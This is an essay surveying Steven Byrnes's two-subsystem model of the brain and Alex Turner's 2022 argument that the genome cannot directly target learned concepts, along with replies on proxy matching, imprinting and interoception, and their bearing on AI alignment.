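Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, approached the subject through instinct in *Human instincts, symbol grounding, and the blank-slate neocortex* (2019). In the 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle had suggested that the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, consists of many copies of one small module, all running the same algorithm. Byrnes put the number of copies at about 150,000. At first he did not take the theory seriously because he could not see how it allowed for the many specific instincts that evolutionary psychologists describe.

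His example was a child who notices that Alice got two cookies while he got only one. The child's cortex represents this fact as a pattern of firing neurons that depends on what that particular brain has learned. The innate circuits that produce indignation have no concept of a cookie, and on Mountcastle's theory the cortex has no built-in concept of unfairness, so some route has to connect the learned pattern to those circuits.

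Byrnes listed seven possible mechanisms. Sweetness is the easiest case, since nerves from the tongue could branch to both the cortex and innate reward circuits. A liking for chocolate also requires the cortex to learn that chocolate predicts a sweet taste. Some instincts might begin with a crude innate detector, such as one that draws a baby's attention to three blobs arranged like eyes and a mouth. Others might depend on timing. A newly hatched chick becomes attached to the most conspicuous moving object around it, which in nature is its mother, so its genes don't need to encode a description of her.

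Two of the mechanisms require no gene for the trait. First, children in similar surroundings learn much the same things, as Elman and his colleagues had also suggested. Byrnes thought this might be why preschoolers say that a dog altered to look like a cat is still a dog. Second, people copy useful practices from one another, such as making fire. If Byrnes is right, a trait's presence in every human culture is weaker evidence of innateness than evolutionary psychologists have often supposed.

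He labelled his account of social emotions wild speculation. In this account, a child first learns to predict his own feelings, which creates connections between the cortex and the innate emotional circuits. The child then uses the same learned model to predict what other people feel. When he expects a treat for himself and a bigger one for Alice, both predictions reach the innate circuits, which respond to the combination with jealousy. Over time the cortex learns a concept of fairness from these reactions.

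The post placed the innate circuits in the amygdala, an almond-shaped structure deep in each side of the brain. Byrnes later added a note saying that he should have written "hypothalamus and brainstem" throughout.

### Which parts learn

In February 2022 Byrnes published a more precise division in the second and third posts of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, which he has since revised, most recently in January 2026. The second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, defines a part of the brain as learning from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance, and become helpful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. Byrnes compares such a part to a memory system, which helps an animal only after it has stored some memories.

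He calls the parts that learn from scratch the Learning Subsystem and the rest, more or less, the Steering Subsystem:

| Side | Regions |
|---|---|
| Learning Subsystem | The whole cortex, including the hippocampus and part of the amygdala; the extended striatum, including the caudate, putamen, nucleus accumbens, lateral septum and another part of the amygdala; the cerebellum |
| Steering Subsystem | The hypothalamus and brainstem; also the habenula, the pineal gland and parts of the pallidum |
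| Mixed or unsettled | The thalamus; the rest of the pallidum |

The striatum lies beneath the cortex and helps to select actions, and the cerebellum, at the back of the head, helps to coordinate movement. The thalamus relays signals to and from the cortex. Byrnes regards it as largely part of the cortex's learning machinery, but it has other functions. He would not be surprised by small exceptions elsewhere.

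The cortex and striatum make up about 80 per cent of the brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10 per cent. Byrnes puts the learned share at more than 90 per cent, though his two rounded figures add up to 90. The proportions would be different if one counted neurons instead, because the cerebellum contains more than half of them. Neither measure shows how much a region contributes to what a person wants.

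The scheme resembles the "triune brain", a popular theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which a reptilian core acquired an emotional layer and then a rational one. Byrnes calls that theory rubbish in the third post, *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple forms of the cortex and the brainstem, and both have since grown more complex. The learning side has expanded most in the animals that behave most flexibly. The telencephalon, which consists mainly of the cortex and striatum, makes up 22 per cent of a frog's brain, 51 per cent of a chicken's, 79 per cent of a chimpanzee's and 87 per cent of a human's.

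### What the learned parts are born with

Byrnes denies that the cortex in his model is a blank slate. Its innate content includes the rules by which connections change and the rules by which neurons turn inputs into outputs. The genome also lays down the large-scale wiring, which determines what each area connects to, and settings such as how fast an area learns. These settings can differ between areas and change with age, so that some areas learn readily only during a sensitive period in childhood. Chemical signals can also alter the settings from moment to moment.

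Byrnes writes that the cortex could contain 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still learn from scratch by his definition, so his claim doesn't limit how much DNA is devoted to the cortex. It rules out only innate connections that produce useful behaviour before any learning.

He also distinguishes between learning from scratch and learning about the outside world. In his invented example, a bird's brainstem has a standard for how a song should sound but no instructions for singing one. The learning part of the bird's brain tries out sounds at random, the brainstem rewards those closer to the standard, and eventually the bird sings well. Every detail of how to produce the song is learned, yet most people would rightly call the song innate, because the standard came from the genes. The example is loosely based on the finding that some dopamine neurons in songbirds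 signal how well the bird is singing. In many real species, though, a young bird memorises an adult's song and practises until its own singing matches, so the standard itself is partly learned.

If human values developed like this imaginary song, people would learn them, but genes would still determine their content. How often that happens depends on how detailed the innate standards are, so it cannot be inferred from the proportion of the brain that learns.

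A neuroscientist who commented on the post asked why evolution would not give the cortex a head start. Animals have seen edges at various angles for as long as they have had eyes, he argued, so it would make sense for edge detectors to be built in. He doubted that an animal has time to learn everything. Byrnes replied that a learner can have built-in preferences without any built-in skill. In a convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, each unit takes input only from a small patch of neighbouring pixels, and the same detector is applied across the whole picture. This design makes the network much quicker to learn from photographs, but its weights start out random and it recognises nothing until trained.

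The commenter also questioned what "randomly initialised" could mean for an organ that grows and learns at the same time. A brain has no obvious starting moment, whether at the first synapse, at birth or when the eyes open. Byrnes, who accepts that learning may begin in the womb, proposed asking instead whether a program that learns from scratch could do the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons. The commenter agreed that it could, though he thought a real brain would get there differently, with shortcuts from evolution. Both sides conceded a lot, because it is easier to show that a learner could do the cortex's job than to show that the cortex is such a learner.

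### Uniform cortex, random wiring

One of Byrnes's theoretical arguments starts from the idea that the whole cortex runs roughly the same algorithm, even though adults use the cortex for seeing, speaking, planning and moving. A single learning algorithm can produce all these abilities if different areas receive different inputs and teaching signals, just as one type of artificial network can learn to generate text, images or music. Byrnes cannot see how a uniform cortex could do so many things without learning them.

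Cortical uniformity is disputed. The cortex varies in thickness, neuron types and number of layers, and one well-known map divides it into 180 areas. Byrnes treats these differences as different settings of one algorithm, and notes that six-layered cortex shades gradually into three-layered cortex. Two unrelated algorithms could hardly blend like that and remain useful at every intermediate stage. A reader of his 2019 post objected that areas of cortex that look alike under a microscope might compute different things, since circuits that engineers evolved on reconfigurable chips turned out to exploit tiny physical quirks. Byrnes replied that millions of years of evolution should have made such differences visible.

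His hypothesis would survive the loss of this argument, since 50,000 different learning algorithms would still satisfy his definition.

The other argument concerns a kind of wiring known as pattern separation. Suppose a restaurant chain wants to predict sales at possible new sites from local unemployment, restaurant ratings and grocery prices. Before training a network, its engineers could combine these figures at random in thousands of ways. Most combinations would be useless, but the network could learn to rely on the few that happened to be informative. Engineers have better methods, which adjust several layers of connections at once. That may be difficult for neurons, but they can easily adjust a single layer, so a wide layer of random combinations could be a good substitute.

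The brain seems to contain such layers. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that each combine a few incoming signals. Similar cells occur in the hippocampus and in the fourth layer of many areas of cortex. Byrnes thinks that within a small cluster, chance decides which cell connects to which input. If so, a given cell's output means something different in every individual, and no gene can specify what to do with it. Whatever receives the output has to learn what it means. Byrnes's answer to the question about a head start is therefore that selection could not remove the need for learning, even if an inborn skill would be an advantage.

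Byrnes gives several reasons for thinking the wiring is random. One is that a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify the exact connections of 50 billion cells. This is not persuasive by itself, since a short rule can set billions of connections. His evidence from fruit flies is better: genetically identical flies differ in the corresponding connections.

The argument is also limited to part of the brain. The neuroscientist in the comments accepted it for the cerebellum and the fruit fly but not for the cortex, where he said the connections out of the fourth layer are not random. Neighbouring cells there also tend to respond to similar things, so evolution could rely on the signal from a cluster even if the individual connections were random. The argument is therefore strongest for the cerebellum, which matters little for values. Byrnes himself notes that people born without one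 can live independently and hold a job.

He says neither argument is the main source of his confidence. For years he has assumed that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch and tried to explain psychological facts on that basis, and he keeps finding explanations that satisfy him. This is a reason to take the idea seriously, but it is weak evidence for anyone else. The theory is flexible enough to attribute early skills to the brainstem and later ones to learning, and someone committed to it may be too easily satisfied. Experiments on newborns and on animals without a cortex can test it more directly.

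### From a taste to a craving

Byrnes compares much of the Steering Subsystem to what programmers call business logic, the code that carries out particular requirements, such as attaching an extra form to a tax return from California. The brain's equivalents include rules for getting goosebumps in the cold and for coordinating the muscles used in vomiting. A mouse's brainstem can make it flee from an expanding dark shape overhead without help from the cortex, which is useful when a single mistake would be fatal.

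Such a rule needs a detector whose location is the same in every mouse. The visual cortex can't provide one, because the DNA can't specify which of its neurons will come to represent an approaching bird, or whether any will. The Steering Subsystem therefore has its own sensory circuits. For vision, it uses the superior colliculus, in the upper brainstem.

The Steering Subsystem's other task is to train the Learning Subsystem. A squirrel's cortex and a person's may learn in similar ways, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts, while a person's might reward social success. Byrnes's favourite example is his own wish for another slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake he had eaten a couple of years earlier. The wish develops in four steps.

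1. **An innate detector responds.** Receptors on his tongue react to the sugar, and their signals reach a taste centre in the brainstem. This works for a food he has never tried before.

2. **The Steering Subsystem sends out a reward and a teaching signal.** The reward strengthens whatever he was doing. The teaching signal tells a particular group of neurons in the Learning Subsystem that they should have been announcing sweet food a moment ago. It only has to be right in hindsight, which is much easier than predicting what a strange cake will taste like.

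3. **A learned predictor adjusts its connections.** It receives many signals from the cortex, some of which are active when he sees the cake or hears its name. In a simple version, the prediction p is a weighted sum of the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and each weight changes in proportion to the error:

   p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

   new wᵢ = wᵢ + α(g − p)xᵢ

Here g is the teaching signal and α sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.5, g is 1, and a single input with strength 1 stands for the cake, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.5 after one taste, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three.

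4. **The thought alone sets off the response.** Many of the neurons that are active when he sees the cake are also active when he imagines it, so the predictor fires without any cake in the room. The Steering Subsystem receives the prediction, may start the flow of saliva, and marks the thought as a good one. A plan that leads to cake now seems attractive.

The Steering Subsystem receives a signal along a connection that has always meant "sweet food soon", because the genome fixed in advance which teaching signal would train the neurons at the other end. Learning determines which thoughts activate that connection, but the Steering Subsystem never acquires the concept of a cake.

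A predictor of this kind works only a fraction of a second ahead. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, the fifth post of the series, Byrnes extends its range by using its own output as a teaching signal whenever no more definite signal arrives. The circuit then trains each prediction on the one that follows it, and can learn to signal that a person will probably eat within the next ten minutes. This is closely related to temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning.

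*Social agency*, a May 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the last part of the story, in which the brain uses its learned model of the world to plan how to get the cake. The post suggests that Byrnes has instead picked up from other people an association between thinking about food and ordering it. If so, people plan from first principles less than Byrnes supposes, and culture shapes more of their behaviour. This would not change Byrnes's account of how he came to like the cake.

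A more serious limitation is that cake is an easy case. The tongue has receptors for sugar, but no sense organ detects unfairness or an important truth, so the four steps have no obvious starting point in those cases. Byrnes acknowledges that social instincts are harder to explain and discusses them in a later post.

### Where wanting comes from

Byrnes nevertheless holds that all motivation ultimately comes from the Steering Subsystem. This sets him apart from Jeff Hawkins, who writes about the brain and whose similar division of it helped inspire Byrnes's own. Hawkins wrote that the neocortex by itself has no goals or values, but also that "we", the intelligent model in the neocortex, imagine a better future that the old brain could ruin. Byrnes replied that a model without goals would not hope for anything. In his view, the wish to understand the universe depends on innate drives just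 as much as hunger does.

Byrnes's main evidence about morality comes from high-functioning sociopaths he has known. He reports that they understood ethics well enough to answer questions about it correctly, but it did not motivate them. He concludes that people learn the concepts of honour and justice, but need innate social drives to care about them. He also argues that if someone tells you to put pebbles in your ears, and you keep asking why, the answers have to end in something you already find motivating. This shows that some desires do not rest on further reasons, but not that those desires are innate, since a learned liking for cake can also end a chain of questions. Byrnes needs his theory of reward to trace that liking back to the genes.

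The Steering Subsystem he describes is complex, with drives behind hunger, pain, disgust, curiosity, awe, sympathy, guilt, jealousy and the sense of fairness, though he does not expect each circuit to match an English word. The introduction to his 2026 revision, *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, repeats that even compassion and justice come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. He therefore accepts most of the premise that evolution gave people many separate rewards. He differs from Yudkowsky on the next step. In his view, a goal such as getting out of debt is not in the genome in any form but arises when innate drives act on learned concepts, and the variety of adult goals reflects both.

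### Revisions and opponents

Byrnes has moved the boundary between the subsystems since 2022. He originally wrote that the whole telencephalon learns from scratch, and put the learned share of the brain at 96 per cent. In July 2024 he removed the pallidum, a structure beneath the striatum, from the learned part because parts of it seemed to be an extension of a brainstem system. He also stopped counting the thalamus, and reduced the figure to "more than 90 per cent". In the January 2026 revision he kept this division but expanded his survey of other people's views.

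He found it surprisingly hard to tell whether neuroscientists agree with him, because few of them ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch. When he asked a veteran of the field for a recent reference, the veteran sent him to a book from the 1990s. He lists Hawkins and the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among his likely supporters. The closest match he has found is *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), in which George Ellis and Mark Solms divide the brain into "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" domains in a similar way. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* later described his scheme favourably. Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many highly specific cost functions, or measures of error, to train different parts of the cortex. On that view, the cortex still learns, but the innate system that trains it may be very elaborate.

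His opponents include Cosmides, Tooby, Pinker and most other evolutionary psychologists, along with the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. Byrnes also disagrees with anyone who describes evolution as "pretraining" the cortex, because a pretrained network has useful abilities from the start. Zador's 2019 paper and *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, published the same year by Blake Richards and 31 co-authors, discuss innateness and learning in the brain as a whole. Byrnes objects that neither addresses the possibility that the cortex differs radically from the brainstem. A colt's ability to walk within hours of birth is evidence against the claim that the brain learns everything, but Byrnes can attribute the walking to the brainstem.

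## Can the genome point at a learned concept? Turner's argument of July 2022

Byrnes could explain a craving for cake because the tongue has receptors for sugar. No receptor detects death, betrayal or high status, yet most people have strong feelings about all three. Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, made a general argument from such cases in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, which he posted on LessWrong on 7 July 2022. He concluded that genes cannot directly install most of what people care about, because people learn their concepts during their lives and no gene can contain the location of a concept that does not exist yet. He called this obstacle information inaccessibility.

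Byrnes had raised the same difficulty in 2019 with his example of Alice's cookies, and he returned to it in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth post of his series. He treated it as a puzzle that evolution had solved, and he tried to work out how. Turner inferred that evolution had mostly not solved it, and that human values therefore needed a different explanation.

### From trees to death

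Turner starts from an engineering problem. Suppose programmers want an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a world model, meaning a store of concepts and predictions about its surroundings, and the programmers would like to write a reward function that looks into the world model and counts the trees. But they have to write it before training, when the network has no concept of a tree, and they cannot predict which of its connections will encode one. Turner argues that the genome faces the same difficulty with the human brain:

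1. People learn their concepts. The human world model is probably in the cortex, whose connections probably start out random.
2. The neurons that store a concept, and the code they use, differ from person to person. Even the broad area that handles language varies, so the cells that encode "death" are likely to vary much more.
3. An innate circuit needs an input that means the same thing in everybody. Genes can connect a circuit to cells with a predictable "neural address", but a learned concept has none.
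4. Genes therefore cannot build a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and stays silent when the person does not.
5. Without such a circuit, genes cannot directly make people afraid of death by attaching fear to the thought of it.

Turner lists eleven detectors that he thinks genes cannot build. Several concern values, such as detectors for thoughts about one's family, seeking power, cheating on a partner, being swindled or another person's higher status. Others would be needed for innate errors of reasoning. For example, if evolution had installed a separate mechanism for the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with a failing project because of what has already been put into it, that mechanism would have to recognise sunk costs. The most abstract detector would detect when a person's basic concepts change. It would help a child who learns that animals are made of cells,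 for example, to go on loving their dog.

Turner was criticising the common habit of concluding that evolution hard-coded a trait because the trait is widespread. In another LessWrong discussion, he compared this to noticing that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is bad at checking whether a string contains an even number of ones, and concluding that its designers had built in machinery to make it bad at this. Selection may explain why a trait spread without explaining which circuits produce it or how they develop.

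The first step is as uncertain as the theory that the cortex learns from scratch. Turner regards that theory as sufficient for his argument but not strictly necessary. The conclusion would still follow if the cortex had a good deal of innate structure, as long as concepts formed in unpredictable places. The second and third steps therefore matter more than the first, and most of the objections concern them.

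### An address that fits in nineteen letters

None of these steps depends on the length of the genome. Zador calculates that 37 bits are enough to specify any one neuron in a human brain, and 19 base pairs of DNA can store 37 bits. If a concept were spread over a thousand neurons, listing them would take less than five kilobytes. The genome has plenty of room for the locations of everything on Turner's list. The difficulty is that a concept's location differs from person to person, and each person's experience determines it long after conception.

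Making the genome a million times longer would not remove the difficulty if people still learned their concepts. A long enough genome could in principle specify the wiring of an entire adult cortex, including a concept of death, but that concept would be innate, and Turner's argument applies only to learned concepts.

Pinker and Marcus responded to the gene shortage by explaining how a short set of rules can build a large structure. Their explanation does not answer Turner, who asks how a rule can connect one part of that structure to something that will appear elsewhere in it, at a place the rule cannot specify.

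### What genes can detect

Turner accepts that genes can build detectors for signals from the senses. His example is an innate circuit that recognises cute faces and releases reward. It could take its input from retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain and are in much the same place in everybody. The circuit would be responding to a pattern of light, so it would respond equally to a doll.

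Turner also accepts that genes influence every learned concept indirectly, just as the code for a machine learning experiment influences everything the trained network does. He denies only that genes can build a circuit that detects a particular thought. He regards this limit as strong evidence that the innate machinery is relatively simple. In his view, it consists of the brain's general learning architecture, its systems for reinforcement learning and for learning by prediction, and settings for how each region learns.

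This last inference is weaker than the rest of the argument. Inaccessibility limits what an innate circuit can respond to, but not how many circuits there can be or how elaborate they are. A genome could specify a thousand separate rewards, each for a different combination of tastes, sounds, shapes and bodily states, without locating a single learned concept. Asterisk describes the innate system in roughly this way, as "an intricate scaffold of intermediate rewards" that are more varied than the reward functions engineers use to train AI. Turner explains in a footnote that by "simple" he means simple compared with a detector for high status, which is compatible with a very long list of drives.

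Yudkowsky's first premise, that selection left people with many inborn rewards, could therefore be true even if Turner is right. Turner's argument is a greater threat to the second premise, that human values are varied because those rewards are varied, since many things people value have no obvious sensory signal.

### Three possibilities

Most people do come to care about their families, by whatever means. Turner set out three possibilities and argued that at least one of them must be true:

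- The genome overcomes inaccessibility, and AI engineers could overcome it too.
- The genome overcomes it by some method that engineers cannot copy.
- The genome cannot directly reach the vast majority of the interesting events, concepts and properties of human thought.

Turner argued that evolution found no method for making the genome point at learned concepts. He thought this would be enormously important for AI alignment if true, as it would be if evolution had found a method that engineers can copy. If there is such a method, engineers should look for it. If there is none, then people acquire dependable attachments to dogs, food and relatives without any circuit that locates those concepts, and engineers might be able to give an AI dependable values without first finding its concepts.

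The three possibilities cover every case, but more than one can be true, since the genome might reach a few important concepts and miss the rest. One reader thought the genome could reach about half of Turner's examples, including power, family, status and being swindled, through rough proxies. A proxy is a simple signal that stands in for something the genome cannot detect directly, as a face-like shape can stand in for a person. The same reader expected the errors of reasoning to arise without a separate detector for each, from the shortcuts that any brain with limited computing power has to take. Turner answered that limited computing power could explain almost any error, so it does little to explain these particular ones.

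### People born blind

Learned concepts might still form in predictable places. The brain's first visual area reliably learns to detect edges, and detectors for shapes might usually form in a particular place next to it. If so, the concept of a person might form at a fixed position relative to both. An innate circuit could then connect to that position.

Turner tests this idea against people who are blind from birth. Their brains develop very different functional areas, so their concept of a person is probably in a different place than it is in sighted people. A circuit wired to the usual place would respond to the wrong thing, and blind people would lose whatever concern for others depended on it. Yet they care about other people. Turner infers that either the circuit has little to do with caring about people, at least in the blind, or it does not exist, which he thinks is the case.

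A reader proposed a more flexible version, in which the genome relies on the distances between concepts. Simple sensations, such as heat at the elbow, have known locations. If a concept's distance from each of them were predictable, those distances might identify its position, much as distances from a few landmarks identify a point on a map. Turner thought his argument about blindness also refuted this version. The reader replied that nobody knows how the physical layout of a brain corresponds to the computation it performs, so a change in the layout might leave the relevant relations intact.

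Turner's argument is strong against the idea that the genome relies on a single circuit that checks a fixed place in the brain, but much weaker if it relies on several innate signals that can substitute for one another. A blind baby still hears voices and feels itself being held, so the genome could have provided other routes to the same attachment.

Turner accepted that evolution might have found some other kind of circuit, and he published a probability for this, which he then revised three times:

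| Date | Probability | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2022 | under 4% | His first estimate |
| Soon afterwards | about 8% | A conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo |
| 29 August 2022 | 3% | A critique of instinct theory from the 1950s |
| 21 October 2024 | 30% | The discovery of gradient routing |

The first figure was for a circuit that detects thoughts about other people. The second was for the claim that the genome reaches "several interesting mental events", and the later figures apparently refer to the same claim.

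The fall to 3 per cent is hard to justify. Konrad Lorenz had attributed the pecking of newly hatched chicks to innate forces. Daniel Lehrman replied, citing research by Kuo, that pecking develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg, and that calling it innate does not help explain how it develops. This is a good reason not to treat "innate" as an explanation. But every normal chick develops inside an egg, so selection can rely on those movements, and the example does not bear on whether an innate circuit can respond to a thought.

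The rise to 30 per cent has a better basis. Gradient routing is a training method that lets engineers choose which part of an artificial network learns from which data. Suppose genes could do something similar, so that one patch of cortex learned mainly when an innate face detector was active. Concepts about people would then tend to form in that patch, and other innate circuits could connect to it in advance. Turner said it was unclear whether the genome can do this, but that it seemed possible. There would be no need to search for a concept, because the genome would influence where it formed.

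### Older controls and bodily signals

Jan Kulveit leads a research group that studies complex systems made up of humans and AIs, and he also works on the theory of agency (see Filan's 2024 interview, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*). He objected that Turner had left out most of evolutionary history. Long before the cortex evolved, genes could direct the growth of a body from a single cell, and organisms without any neurons sought food and avoided danger. The genome therefore already contained elaborate systems for regulating the body towards particular states. When larger learning brains evolved, genes could connect them to these older control systems, so the brains' goals did not have to be defined in terms of raw sensory input.

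Kulveit thinks that the main connection is interoception, the sense of the body's internal condition. He explains how it works in terms of predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its inputs and tries to reduce the error:

error = (predicted state − sensed state)²

A brain can reduce the error by changing its prediction or, in the extension of the theory called active inference, by acting to change what it senses. Suppose genes fix one prediction at "not hungry". When the body sends hunger signals, the brain cannot revise that prediction, so it can remove the error only by eating. It then learns whatever helps it eat, including what food looks like and where to find it. Older machinery already detects hunger, so the genome doesn't have to define hunger again for the cortex.

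Kulveit had used the same idea in *Multi agent minds and AI alignment*, where several such fixed predictions, such as "not being hungry" and "seek reproduction", compete and bargain like separate agents within one person. In his reply to Turner, he argued that these predictions let the genome point to things like sex or love for family fairly easily. He was not sure whether Turner would count this as direct or indirect access.

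Turner accepted the history. He also said our distant ancestors might have had simpler world models, in which evolution could have built food detectors that we inherited, though he did not think this likely. But he did not see how bodily signals would make love for one's family easier to specify. He added that family is a fairly easy case anyway, since a child can usually see and hear some relatives.

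In a later review, Kulveit wrote that Turner's post was influential but "led many people to become confused". He argued that the cortex learns its concepts partly to predict bodily signals, so the concepts that matter are connected to the older systems from the start. He suggested that anybody can check this by imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon and noticing how their body reacts. Turner agreed that his post should have said more about the older control systems, and that the genome may well have more access than he had supposed. But he still asked what evidence there was that this access extended to abstract concepts.

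Kulveit's example shows that a thought can set off an innate reaction, as Byrnes's memory of cake did, but not that the innate system can tell one thought from another. An armed stranger and a difficult exam may both make the heart race, and the older circuits may register only that something frightening is coming. That may be enough to make people avoid both, but it is less helpful for instilling values that have no characteristic bodily state, such as a preference for true beliefs over comforting ones.

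### Imprinting and proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, who had proposed the universal learning machine in 2015, chose the first of Turner's three possibilities. He argued that evolution had to overcome inaccessibility repeatedly, because innate circuits could not otherwise have used learned ones. He calls the general solution proxy matching. The genome specifies a simple detector whose activity correlates with the learned circuit to be located. The correlation only has to be good enough during one stage of development, after which the learned circuit takes over.

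His clearest example is imprinting, the attachment that Byrnes had also described in newly hatched chicks. It works as follows:

1. An innate circuit responds to large moving things that stay nearby. Around a normal nest, these are almost always the chick's parents.
2. Meanwhile, the learning part of the brain develops its own representations of whatever the chick sees, including its mother.
3. During a sensitive period, the brain strengthens connections from whichever learned neurons are active when the innate detector is active.
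4. When the period ends, the learned neurons control the chick's following. It now follows its own mother, or a very good imitation of her, and ignores other large moving things.

Suppose that neurons representing the mother are active 90 per cent of the time when the detector fires and 5 per cent of the time when it does not, while neurons representing a water trough are active 30 per cent of the time in both cases. A rule that strengthens connections between cells that fire together, and weakens them when one fires alone, will select the neurons representing the mother and not those representing the trough. The rule would work wherever those neurons were, as long as connections from many neurons representing learned concepts reached the circuit. This directly answers the third step of Turner's argument, because the circuit can acquire the right input without having an address for it.

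The mechanism is close to the one Byrnes proposed for cake. In his learning rule, the innate detector would supply the teaching signal g, and the learning speed α would fall to zero at the end of the sensitive period. If α stayed high, the chick would keep adjusting its attachment to match the crude detector, and might start following a passing cow.

Proxy matching should also fail in predictable ways, since a young brain cannot tell when the proxy has led it to the wrong thing. For example, a chick can become attached to a human or a glider during the sensitive period. Cannell thinks sexual attraction is an extension of imprinting in which innate circuits respond to body shape, symmetry and other signs. This would explain why people are attracted to pictures, and even very abstract drawings, of human figures. He gives a similar explanation of the Westermarck effect, the lack of attraction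 between people who grew up together. If the brain uses childhood familiarity as a proxy for kinship, the inhibition should fail between relatives who grew up apart, and he says it does.

Cannell extends the account to complex emotions by combining proxies. Jealousy might need two stages. Innate signals would first attach desire to a particular person. Other circuits would then respond to signs of interest between people, such as long looks, smiles, laughter and touching. Together these could pick out the learned concept that the person one desires is attracted to somebody else. Empathy could begin with faces and voices, which show emotions in ways that other people's innate circuits can detect. For anger, Cannell points out that people lose their temper with inanimate objects, as one would expect if a rough proxy triggers it.

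Turner replied that he could not see how this reliably located learned concepts. Cannell answered that the method is reliable enough when the early environment is normal, and that his examples of failure were the failures the method should have. Turner made a related objection to the reader who had appealed to rough proxies. He argued that imprinting depends on things a chick can see, so inaccessibility was never an obstacle to it. He asked what the proxy could be for the thought that somebody is cheating you, and found every candidate he could think of implausible.

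Much of this dispute is about what to call the same mechanism. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University who worked with Turner, agreed that innate circuits can shape what an animal learns through signals from its senses, and used imprinting as an example. But the reader who had raised proxies pointed out a real difference between two ways imprinting might work. The detector might help the brain identify a learned concept, which other innate circuits could then use. Or it might only release reward, so that the animal learns to seek whatever brings the reward and develops a concept of it along the way. Only the first would give genes a lasting connection to the concept. The reader expected that both happen, and nothing in the exchange ruled either out.

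Cannell's theory is most convincing for imprinting, where the proxy and its failures are well known. It is much less convincing for jealousy, because he chose the proxies after deciding which emotion he needed to explain, and someone as ingenious could probably suggest a set for any emotion. Turner's demand for a specific proxy is therefore fair, at least until someone tests the proposals.

### Picking out a concept by examples

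Another reader suggested that the genome could specify a concept by giving conditions for it to meet. In a deliberately crude example, DNA would encode ten pictures of trees. Once the brain had matured, it could search for the neuron that responded most strongly to all ten and connect that neuron to an innate circuit. The pictures would only have to separate the right concept from the others the brain had learned, without defining exactly what counts as a tree.

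Storage would be no problem, since ten black-and-white pictures of 1,000 dots each would need 10,000 bits, or 5,000 base pairs. The reader expected DNA to contain more compact conditions rather than literal pictures. These might identify the concept of death as whatever follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. Small children often endanger themselves without apparent fear, which would make sense if fear could be connected to the concept of death only after they had learned it.

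A reply in defence of Turner argued against the idea that the aversion to death is innate. People in different cultures have very different ideas of death. Children often have to be told that it is bad, and that the dead person has not just gone far away or fallen into a long sleep. If the aversion were innate, they should acquire it as soon as they understood the idea. People may also dislike death simply because it prevents them from getting almost everything else they want. The writer added that people can hate the thought of things evolution surely did not prepare them for, and gave the example of his or her own arm turning into a balloon animal.

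The first reader answered that the ideas need to agree only on features that mattered to our ancestors. People who believe in ghosts still know that a dead lion cannot kill them. But the reader conceded that the fear of death might derive from other fears. Cannell, despite his belief in proxy matching, also thought that the fear of death followed from a general desire to keep one's options open. The thought of death was Turner's main example of something genes cannot detect, and on both accounts people could fear death without an innate detector for it.

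Another problem is that the suggested conditions contain concepts of their own. Turner thought that illness, unconsciousness and loss of power would be as inaccessible to the genome as death. Pain is different because it has its own nerves. The proposal also requires machinery to test the conditions on a mature brain and connect the best match to the right circuit, and nobody in the discussion described how neurons could do this. Imprinting avoids that difficulty because the brain gets the examples from the world while it is learning.

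Turner and the reader disagreed less than it first seemed. The reader expected only a few things to be innate and the rest to emerge from interactions among them. Turner accepted that some complicated genome could in theory detect the thought of death, and gave a probability of 4 to 8 per cent that such methods explain much of human thought. They differed more about AI. The reader expected picking out concepts by example to work in people and perhaps in current networks, but to fail in much more powerful systems with unfamiliar concepts. The reader therefore favoured the second of Turner's three possibilities.

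A third reader suggested that the brain could pick out a child's family more simply, by storing the face it sees most often in early childhood, or the faces of people who smell like amniotic fluid, the liquid around a baby in the womb. Someone on Turner's side replied that the genome could certainly do such things, but they would probably not locate the learned concept of family. This seems right, but a child who loves those particular people has most of what selection would have favoured.

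### What "inaccessible" means

Richard Ngo complained that words such as "inaccessible" and "intractable" were too strong for such a complex subject. He argued that people may disagree about whether a given method counts as roundabout or as direct specification. He found it hard to tell whether he disagreed with Turner and Pope or only with their wording. Turner answered that he had considered adding "seem" to the title but left the title unchanged because it described what he believed. He thought he had made his meaning clear by defining the kind of circuit he had in mind, one that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about death.

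The definition is clear but sets a high standard. Hardly any neural circuit responds to exactly one thing, and the chick's circuit certainly does not. A detector that responded to most thoughts about one's family, and to a few thoughts about close friends, would fail Turner's test but still do most of what evolutionary psychologists want from an innate mechanism. Byrnes shares Turner's view that the innate reward system is much simpler than adult desires, but he also had some reservations about Turner's wording. In the discussion of Geoffrey Miller's critique *The heritability of human values*, which argued from genetic differences between people, Byrnes quoted the passage about death and wrote that he was "not sure I would have said it that way".

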